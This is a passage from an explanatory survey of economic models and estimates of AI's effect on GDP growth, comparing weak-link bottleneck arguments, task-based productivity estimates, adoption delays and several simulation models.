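The largest gains in the table are hard to get quickly, because they require people to change occupations. An accountant whom AI replaces might need years to become an electrician. If σ is 0.3 and workers stay in their occupations, infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise output by 35 percent, or 6 percent a year if the change took five years. If the change took 20 years and everyone had time to switch occupations, output would rise 2.7-fold, or 5 percent a year. Either rate would be extraordinary by historical standards, but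 far below 30 percent.

Davidson also answered that AI would not stop at half. Once people had all the therapy and legal advice they wanted, AI systems could turn to other things people would pay for, such as running construction robots or researching how people could live much longer. In the formula, s would keep rising. The disagreement is then more about how fast AI can take on new tasks than about σ.

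### Automation's part in past growth

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast machines have taken on new tasks since 1950 and how much that contributed to growth. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while people improve very little. They estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

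They then imagined that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Private business would have lost 87 percent of its total factor productivity (TFP) growth up to 2023, with TFP growing by about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent. On this account, fast-improving machines raised growth mainly because firms kept giving them new tasks.

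The 87 percent is a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the necessary tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and little of the result remains. The 87 percent also depends on σ, and a value of 0.1 lowers it to 57. The summary of their February 2026 talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) put automation's share of past growth at around half.

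### What infinite software would add

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent if σ is 1/2, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. If all the programmers moved to other work, they would add roughly another 2 percent.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects explosive economic growth simply because AI can write code. It is less informative about AI in general, because it covers only the work that software does today. A program that can drive a lorry or read an X-ray takes over tasks now counted in other industries, so s would no longer be 2 percent.

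Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does half of all human work, which they use to represent cognitive work. That half earns about a third of GDP, and with σ at 0.3, making it infinitely productive raises GDP by a little under a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Chad Jones's essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2 and inputs do not move between tasks. If they did move, output would more than double.

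### The simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation speeds up research, and research produces better machines that can take over more tasks. They simulate it first with machines improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole, and then with machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry. Chad Jones calls the second case "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026, which contain newer results than the March draft of the paper.

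| | Machines improve at past pace | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% | 13% |
| Income in 2040, compared with the old trend | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |

On the slow path, income in 2060 is only 15 percent above the old trend. On the fast path, income reaches 23.5 times the old trend by about 2050, which requires growth to average nearly 25 percent a year during the 2040s. Since growth starts that decade at 13 percent and keeps rising, it must pass 30 percent before the decade ends. In the March draft, income on the fast path becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

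The best-known model of weak links can produce explosive growth about 20 years from now if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers did, which is a demanding condition. That scenario also starts with growth at more than twice the American trend, so its dates are not a forecast for today's economy.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds back on itself. If machines never take over some essential tasks, growth ends up at the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If machines take over everything, growth explodes. In their main case, people always do some tasks but the share shrinks towards zero, and the outcome depends on a number they call Φ:

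Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + x/(1 − σ)) / current growth rate

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, but rises towards a fixed rate of Φn/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth. If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, output grows by 3 percent a year and σ is 0.3, then Φ is about 1 at the past automation rate of 1.7 percent and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent.

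Their more exact value of Φ for the slow path is 0.95. If population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, although the economy takes far longer than a century to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent. Nobody can measure Φ well enough to choose between those figures, so the model is much more informative about the next few decades than about the distant future.

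Even the growth rates for this century are still changing. The highest rate marked on the slow path was 4.3 percent in Chad Jones's February 2026 slides and 3.0 percent in his May slides.

### Replies: faster automation, and AI that works on the weak links

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he or she expects machines to take over human tasks much sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. On this view, once people no longer do the weak links, their σ no longer matters, and growth is limited by things like energy.

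In the model, with σ at 0.3, sustained growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 18 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is ten times the past rate of automation and more than four times the rate in the computer industry. It would halve the tasks left to people in less than four years.

This no longer looks impossible in some office work, given how quickly Claude has come to lead more of Anthropic's research. But people still supervise that work, and Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated only when machines do it without people. Physical work is further behind. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, partly because AI has improved so quickly on tests of cognitive tasks, but those tests do not show that a robot can work safely in a stranger's house. Factories would also have to build enough robots,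 and even the output Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030 would be small compared with the American workforce.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would direct their research at the bottlenecks. Under the Baumol effect, the slowest-improving tasks take a growing share of spending, so whoever speeds one up can earn a great deal. But that incentive has existed for decades in building, hospitals and schools, and inventors have not made them improve as fast as computers. AI would have to make such problems easier to solve, as well as more profitable to solve.

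AI might also help people do the weak links better without replacing the people. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti treat machines and people as alternatives within each task, so in their model better machines never improve the work people do. Davidson had suggested to Benjamin Jones that AI could guide workers in real time, so that a novice plumber could work with an expert's knowledge. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by judgement, informed by low past estimates. Expert guidance could raise that rate for some years, though the physical work would still limit how much a plumber could do.

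In other models, automation can overcome the Baumol effect, just as it can overcome bottlenecks in research in the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines spread to new tasks fast enough to take over the whole economy in the long run, even with σ below 1.

Benjamin Jones still doubts that machines will spread that far. In a 2026 KQED podcast, he argued that automation never takes over everything and always creates bottlenecks that only people can resolve. He worries about mediocre AI, arguing in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that automation can be good for workers only if AI vastly outperforms them. Jones and Tonetti's accounting points to the same danger, since a machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces adds almost nothing to output.

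### What would decide the question

GDP figures will not soon show whether machines will eventually take over every task, because on Jones and Tonetti's slow path, growth is almost the same for 75 years either way.

The answer also does not depend on whether machines ever take over the last task. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at 95 percent of today's tasks and all workers moved to the other 5 percent. With σ at 0.3, output would rise 72-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30 percent. If nobody could move, output would rise only 3.6-fold, enough for five years of such growth.

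The most useful evidence would be the rate at which machines take over the tasks people still do across the whole economy, including physical work. The weak-link economists are right about the coming decades if that rate stays near 2 percent a year, and wrong if it rises towards 18 percent and stays there.

Some of that evidence could come within a few years. Jones and Tonetti name tasks they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Rewiring is the best test, because an expanding economy needs a lot of it and customers can easily compare a robot's price with an electrician's.

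## The case for smaller or slower gains in the next 10 to 15 years

Many economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly over the next 10 to 15 years. Some estimate how much AI will save on each task and add up the savings. Others expect AI to become extremely capable but think firms, customers and governments will take a long time to change. If AI improves much faster than the task estimates assume, those estimates will be too low, but the argument about slow change could still be right.

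### Adding up the savings on each task

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known estimate of this kind, using a standard result called Hulten's theorem:

gain in total factor productivity (TFP) = affected tasks' share of GDP × average saving on those tasks

If a firm spends a tenth of its budget on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper, the firm saves 2 percent overall. The theorem applies the same reasoning to the whole economy.

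Acemoglu used two studies to estimate the share of tasks that AI would affect. In the first, the language model GPT-4 rated about 19,000 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do. He counted a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of it. Exposed tasks made up 20 percent of the American economy, measured by pay. But using AI isn't always worth the cost. The second study estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Acemoglu assumed that the same share applied to all exposed tasks, so he estimated that AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of all tasks within ten years.

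For the savings, he averaged two experiments. Professionals who used ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved queries 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed work, so the total saving is 14.4 percent, and

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

AI would therefore raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a survey of published estimates, lists 0.71 percent, which comes from an earlier draft. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 0.9 to 1.6 percent, because firms would also invest more. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested work that AI can learn easily. AI should save less on work where success depends on context and is hard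 to measure, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times as much. Their share of exposed tasks, 60 percent, comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires rather than its tasks. They expect half of those tasks to become profitable to do with AI, because the cost of computing has been falling by about 22 percent a year. They also put the labour saving at 40 percent, partly because they include an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu left that experiment out of his main estimate because the assistant's training suited the task unusually well.

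The last two columns of the table apply each paper's saving to every task in the economy.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Every task, saving as in column 1 | Every task, saving as in column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those that AI can do profitably | 23% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 53.5% | 57% |
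| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 14.4% | 22.8% |
| Average per year | 0.07% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The tenfold gap comes from differences in four inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers and finds that Aghion and Bunel's figure is 3 times as high for exposure, 2.2 times for profitability, 1.5 times for the saving and 1.07 times for labour's share. Multiplied together, these differences come to about ten. Aghion and Bunel's range is 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, which includes Acemoglu's estimate.

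Acemoglu's least convincing input is the 23 percent, because it is based on a single branch of AI and on the assumption that AI won't get cheaper for ten years. He reports that even with cheaper computing, the total gain would be around 0.9 percent. Aghion and Bunel's least convincing input is the 60 percent, because the study they took it from didn't measure shares of GDP, and they assume that what it did measure is similar.

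Other institutions' estimates mostly fall between these two. *Miracle or Myth?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, adds only 0.1 points, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. Haskel and Corrado report a wider range, from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year, for estimates of growth in output per worker or per hour.

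### If AI affected every task

Even when AI affects every task, the formula gives TFP gains of only 14 to 23 percent. Higher productivity also encourages investment, which would raise the eventual gain in output to about 25 to 41 percent if workers receive 60 percent of income. Spread over ten years, that would add 2.3 to 3.5 points to annual growth. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year would grow by 4 to 6 percent, then return to 2 percent once every firm had adopted AI.

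*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with a timetable based on how earlier technologies spread. It projects that AI's contribution to growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade. GDP is 1.5 percent above its previous path in 2035 and 3.7 percent above it in 2075, so the 40 years after 2035 add only 2.2 points. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern to the light bulb, which raised productivity as it spread but stopped adding to growth once everyone had one.

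These calculations are of little use for judging AI that can replace workers completely, because the formula is accurate only for small changes. If AI made all labour free, the formula would give a gain of 53.5 percent. But costs would fall by 53.5 percent, so the same money would buy 2.15 times as much, a gain of 115 percent. Even that figure does not account for the main argument for explosive growth, that an economy could keep adding machine workers after the first savings.

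The calculations also leave out new tasks and most of AI's effect on research. Acemoglu excluded scientific breakthroughs because he thought large ones were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave research out of their figure but think AI's effect on it could raise growth permanently. They compare AI with better glass polishing, which let people see microorganisms for the first time. Cunningham summarises a 2023 estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that includes such an effect. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, which adds 18 percent to output because those workers produce 60 percent of it. They then add one percentage point to annual growth for faster innovation. Output nearly doubles in 20 years, but that is still growth of only about 3.3 percent a year.

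The estimates' biggest omission is more capable AI. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5 on tasks that took people 20 to 30 minutes, and people still did part of the work. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks without help. When AI does a task alone, the saving on labour can be far more than 27 or 40 percent. The estimates therefore best describe the gain from giving workers an assistant like those of 2023. They show that such assistants could not cause explosive growth, however widely people used them.

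### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas do not rely on AI staying weak. They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, and they still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They are answering people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30 percent or more. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

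1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The share of spending that goes to automated industries matters because of the Baumol effect, in which industries count for less in GDP as their prices fall. Suppose automated industries grow by 45 percent a year and everything else grows by 5 percent. If automated industries receive 60 percent of spending, GDP grows by 29 percent. If their prices fall and their share drops to 20 percent, GDP grows by only 13 percent, even though their output is rising just as fast.

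Moll and Imas name several things that could keep drawing spending away from automated industries, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods". In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes relational goods as goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. For example, some parents might want a human teacher even if an AI tutor taught better. This argument goes further than the one about weak links, because people could remain a bottleneck even if machines could do everything. It is also harder to test, because nobody knows how much people would spend on human company and craftsmanship if everything else became very cheap.

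If workers lost their wages, owners of capital would have to sustain demand by spending the money themselves or investing it in more machines. Firms might not build factories if they doubted that anyone would buy the products. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models something close to this. In its extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet GDP growth still rises to 15 percent. Moll and Imas point out that growth stays well below 10 percent in the paper's other two scenarios.

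The remaining two conditions look less essential. Cyber incidents would have to destroy about 15 percent of output to reduce one year's growth from 30 to 10 percent, and the damage would have to increase every year to keep growth that low. Some routes to explosive growth also don't require AI to automate research, since robots could build more robots with existing technology. Growth over the next 10 to 15 years therefore depends mostly on how fast automation spreads and what people buy.

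Moll and Imas stress that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. The baseline is still far above most of the task estimates. An economy growing 4.5 percent a year becomes 1.9 times as large in 15 years, compared with 1.4 times at 2.1 percent, which is roughly today's American growth per person plus Acemoglu's gain.

### Replacing equipment

Even if AI invented much better technology, somebody would still have to build it. In his comments on Davidson's report, Jones argued that doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require new kinds of equipment. When people moved from horses to aircraft, they had to build airports and supply chains and train people to run them, and they no longer needed stables or coach drivers. He imagined that the next step might be underground hypersonic trains that cross the United States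 in a minute. Even if engineers knew how to build them, the country would need vast new infrastructure, and its aircraft would become worthless.

Old equipment would matter less if the economy were already growing explosively. If the capital stock grew by 30 percent a year, today's capital would make up only 7 percent of it after ten years, even if firms scrapped nothing. Building that fast is harder, though Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could do it without new technology, by making more of the kinds of machines that already exist. But passengers have little use for 14 times as many of today's aircraft, so Jones's point still applies to things like travel.

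### Reorganising work

Firms often have to reorganise before a new technology is of much use to them. Aghion and Bunel give the example of electricity. The first factories to use it kept their machines lined up along a central rotating shaft, an arrangement left over from water-powered mills, and gained little. In the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run by itself, so managers could place machines in the order the work required, which led to the assembly line. The gains came about 30 years after the technology was invented. European productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, then fell to 1.4 percent afterwards.

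*Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart 2024) gives other examples of slow adoption. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power completely. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt began using tractors in the 1920s, but those in the Corn Belt took another 20 years to adopt them widely. Automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace operators. Rinehart concludes that explosive growth would require firms and consumers to adopt AI without any friction. That is too strong, because even with construction delays, the economy in Binder's model grows by more than 50 percent a year if nothing is consumed. But Binder assumes that firms have already automated everything, and Rinehart's examples concern how long that automation takes.

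Reorganisation can even make productivity look worse at first. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes a "J-curve", in which firms spend time and money on changes that produce no measurable output immediately. For example, an insurer might pay staff for two years to rebuild its claims process around AI while handling no more claims than before. Measured productivity falls, then rises once the new process works. A few years of weak productivity figures would therefore not settle whether AI had failed or whether a boom was coming.

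The comparison with electricity gives very different dates for the gains from AI depending on the starting point. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that a 30-year lag would bring the gains in the next few years. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

### How fast AI is spreading

People have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity or tractors. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Within 24 months, some 40 percent of Americans were using it, twice the internet's rate over a similar period, according to Pictet Asset Management's *Surveying forecasts of AI’s economic effects*. Most office workers already had the computers they needed to start using a chatbot, whereas farmers had to buy a tractor first.

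Firms had changed less at that stage. In research that Cunningham summarises, fewer than 5 percent of American firms had adopted AI in early 2024, and although 75 percent of large firms in the euro area used it, fewer than a quarter of employees did so regularly. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but in *The AI Moment?* (2026), Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, still described adoption as evolving and the effect on productivity as uncertain. Acemoglu similarly wrote in *AI and Growth*, the Kent Clark Center's survey of economists, that applications take time to perfect and then to adopt in complex organisations.

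Task-based estimates depend heavily on how quickly AI is adopted. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) compare slow, medium and fast adoption in the G7 countries. In the countries most exposed to AI, they estimate that it adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, depending on the speed of adoption. Fast adoption can therefore roughly triple the gain, but growth is still far from 30 percent if AI only makes existing work somewhat cheaper.

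AI might also shorten the delay. A capable AI system could study how a firm works, rewrite its software and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Anthropic's experience suggests this can happen quickly, given how much of its research Claude came to lead within six months. But an AI company is an unusually easy place to start, because most of its work is on computers and its staff know the technology better than anyone. Moll and Imas think people in such places expect too much because they assume the rest of the economy resembles what they see around them.

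### Resistance and competition between countries

Some people will try to stop AI from replacing them. Jones expects resistance from the owners of old equipment, workers such as pilots whose skills would lose their value, and doctors and lawyers. He also doubts that governments would soon dismiss most of their own employees, who often belong to powerful unions. Workers already seek protection from new technology and foreign competition when the economy grows 2 or 3 percent a year, and far more of them would lose their jobs at once if it grew 30 percent.

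Davidson agreed that politics could delay growth significantly, but he suggested ways around the delay. Where the law requires a human professional, AI might do most of the work while the professional gives formal approval. Jones replied that the human part would then become the bottleneck. How much it would limit output depends on how long approval takes. If a doctor needed five minutes to approve a consultation that used to take an hour, each doctor could treat 12 times as many patients. If the law required the doctor to repeat half the work, each doctor could treat only twice as many.

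According to Cunningham, researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated that European rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce the gains from AI by more than 30 percent. The estimate depends on their assumption that the rules halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply, and it starts from small gains, about 1 percent over five years. It suggests that ordinary regulation would reduce growth without stopping it, but the response to mass unemployment might be much harsher.

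Davidson's main reply was that resistance would have to succeed everywhere. If one region let AI and robots automate its economy, it would grow explosively. Other regions would then copy it, or its economy would eventually become larger than all of theirs combined. Governments that feared falling behind a military rival might automate before then.

This argument is strong over a century, but over 10 to 15 years its strength depends on the size of the region. Suppose a region that produces 1 percent of world output grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. After ten years, the region produces 9 percent of world output, and the world economy is growing by less than 6 percent a year. The region would take almost 20 years to produce as much as the rest of the world combined. A small region would also have to buy chips, machinery and materials from countries that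 might refuse to sell them.

If the region produced a quarter of world output, about as much as the United States, world growth would pass 20 percent within about seven years. But a country of that size has many doctors, lawyers, pilots and public employees who can vote, and Jones expects such people to resist.

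## Why economic simulations disagree

Economists use simulations to turn assumptions about AI into a path for GDP. The headline growth rates in three recent simulations are about 30 percent a year, about 18 percent, and 2.4 to 15 percent depending on the scenario. All three divide work into tasks and give machines more of them over time. All three set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1, so the tasks that machines cannot do hold back output. The simulations differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the work.

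### Epoch AI: computing power buys automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a world economy run by an imaginary planner. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary buildings and machinery, AI chips, and research into better chips and AI software. The planner tries to maximize people's total consumption over time, giving later consumption somewhat less weight.

With more chips, the planner can train more capable AI and run more copies of it. By default, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start and all of them after a training run of about 10^36.5 calculations. That is some 60 billion times larger than the largest run when Epoch AI built the model, though better software can supply part of the increase. Each of the last six tenfold increases before that point lets AI do roughly another 15 percent of tasks. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's estimates, which use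 comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

Running AI is cheap by comparison. At the model's starting prices, the hardware to replace one worker costs about $1 million for the hardest task but about $30 for a task of medium difficulty. The planner can run a great many AI workers on the tasks AI has learned, so the remaining tasks soon limit output.

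The model's production equation gives the most that AI can add at each stage. Suppose AI workers are unlimited in a share f of tasks, people move to the other tasks, and the amount of ordinary capital stays the same. Labour's share of income is 65 percent in this model, so output rises by a factor of

(1 − f)^(−0.65/(1 − σ))

The table uses the default σ of about 0.6.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output (before = 1) | Average growth if this takes 5 years | Average growth if this takes 20 years |
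|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 3.1 | 26% | 6% |
| 70% | 7.3 | 49% | 10% |

Extra capital would raise these figures, and a limited number of AI workers would lower them.

In the full simulation, automation happens very fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of them. Cunningham gives the main result as 30 percent annual growth by 2035 under the default settings.

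The speed comes from investment. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Actual investment that year was far smaller, and the model's own estimate of what major AI firms spent on computing in 2024 is around $200 billion. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a comparable amount every year. In the default run, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

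In a comment that Cunningham quotes, Ege Erdil, the lead author, also denies predicting that American GDP will grow by an average of 30 percent a year over the next ten years. He says the model gives that result with some reasonable settings, but his own "timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

Epoch AI added three optional settings to make the model less aggressive. In Potlogea and Ho's cautious run, the planner undervalues AI research tenfold, expects a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and cannot move displaced workers to other tasks. Growth is then 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive only around full automation. The first two settings alone reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain this gap. They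 take it as some evidence that people invest too little in AI, but it could equally mean that the model overestimates how much automation a given investment produces.

Building quickly costs extra in *GATE*, though the extra cost is mild for ordinary capital. An economy that spent as much on new capital in one year as its whole capital stock was worth would waste 27 percent of the money, according to the model's equation. (The paper's text gives a loss of around 70 percent, which doesn't match the equation.) The extra cost rises more steeply for chips.

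Two other simplifications have opposite effects on growth. The model doesn't require robots for physical work, so AI can lay bricks as soon as it has enough computing power, which makes growth too fast. The model also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which makes growth too slow. Epoch AI left out such improvements partly because, with many settings, they would make growth accelerate towards infinity, which is hard to handle in a model that maximises people's consumption over time.

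### Korinek and Suh: a timetable for full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing they require. Machines can take over any task whose complexity is below an index that rises exponentially. Korinek and Suh choose the date of full automation themselves, whereas in Epoch AI's model it depends on investment in AI. Full automation is 20 years away in their main scenario for artificial general intelligence and five years away in a faster one. In a third scenario, tasks have no upper limit of complexity, so some are always left for people.

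According to Cunningham's draft summary, full automation in 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18 percent a year. In the five-year scenario, output doubles every four years, which is growth of 19 percent. The two rates are almost the same because, as in the simpler models of full automation, growth eventually depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. The date of full automation affects only when that growth begins.

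According to the same summary, wages in the main scenario fall by about 85 percent. While some tasks still need people, machines make those people scarcer and more valuable. Once automation passes a critical point, employers can use a machine for any task, so a worker can earn no more than the machine would cost. Everyone in this model keeps a job because wages fall far enough. Replacing scarce workers with abundant machines causes both the fast growth and the collapse in wages.

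### The Anthropic Institute: three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's economics team built a model of the United States that runs to the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues, including Chad Jones, describe it as a way to compare assumptions and attach no probabilities to its scenarios. In the model, AI does only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The model sets σ to 0.5, and its GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

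| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
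| GDP growth over the last 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The first two rows multiply together, so modest differences in each produce a large difference in how much work AI does. For example, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults the same questions. The median answers were that AI could affect 44 percent of work, close to the extreme scenario, but that people would use it for only 40 percent of that work. The median result for GDP was a gain of 8.6 percent, about the same as in the substantial scenario.

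In the extreme scenario, AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) by 13 percent. The rest of the GDP gain comes from investment, because AI makes capital more profitable, which raises the capital stock to 56 percent above its no-AI level. Unemployment reduces the gain. If cognitive workers' wages fell at once to the level that kept them employed, GDP would be 37 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent.

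The result also depends on how readily people supply capital, which nobody has measured for an AI boom. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, the extreme scenario would raise GDP by 21 percent. If investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the old return, the gain would be 43 percent.

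Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, reports growth of 15 percent a year and a doubling time of 4.5 years in the extreme scenario. An economy growing 15 percent a year, compounded annually, would take about five years to double. The 4.5-year figure is correct for the model because its growth rate is 15.4 percent compounded continuously (0.693 / 0.154 = 4.5), which is equivalent to 16.6 percent compounded annually. The simulation ends after the year in which growth reaches that rate, so it doesn't include the doubling.

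### Why innovation adds so little

Faster innovation raises productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030 in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume that the country spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so AI increases research only as much as it increases GDP. A third more research makes the stock of ideas grow at most a third faster, which adds about half a percentage point to its normal growth rate of 1.67 percent a year. This increase builds up only in the last few years of the simulation, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Even if research stayed a third higher permanently, the stock would end up only about 10 percent larger, because ideas get harder to find.

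The result would be very different if large numbers of AI workers could do research directly. If they multiplied research effort by ten, ideas would at first grow by 17 percent a year under the same equation, but growth would slow to about 2 percent a year by the time the stock of ideas had doubled.

In the model, new ideas also cannot automate any further tasks. The model takes the improvement of AI as given, through its assumptions about what AI can do, and counts AI's effect on other research separately. So it does not show that AI research matters little, and Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound, and at least two economists who reviewed a draft thought they had underestimated how much AI could speed up technology. Some reviewers also thought the extreme scenario was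 better read as a thought experiment.

### Why leaving out robots matters

In this model, robots would make little difference before 2030 but a large difference afterwards. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, while people still did all the physical work and investors supplied capital at the same return as before. Output in the model would rise 2.7-fold if nobody changed occupation and about sevenfold if every cognitive worker moved to a physical job. These increases equal 3.7 and 7.5 years of growth at 30 percent a year, respectively. After that, growth would depend on how fast people improved at physical work.

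The extreme scenario is still well below either limit in 2030, but workers in physical and personal-service jobs are already scarce enough to push their wages 34 percent above the no-AI path. Robots that could do these jobs would remove the limit. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave robots out, so their 15 percent growth rate is not a maximum, and the model can't show whether it would last.

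### Comparing the assumptions

| | *GATE*, default settings | Korinek and Suh | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated, and by when | Most tasks within 20 years | All tasks in 20 or 5 years | 30% done with AI by 2030, nine tenths of that without a person |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | About 0.6 | Below 1 | 0.5 |
| Physical work | AI does it once it has enough computing power | Machines eventually do it all | People do all of it |
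| Investment response | 24% of world output goes into AI in the first year | Machines become abundant compared with people | Capital stock 56% larger by 2030 |
| Research feedback | Improves AI chips and software only | Automation follows a set timetable | Research grows with GDP but automates nothing |
| Obstacles to adoption | Extra cost of building quickly | Wages fall, but everyone stays employed | People use AI for 60% of the work it can affect, and displaced workers are slow to find jobs |
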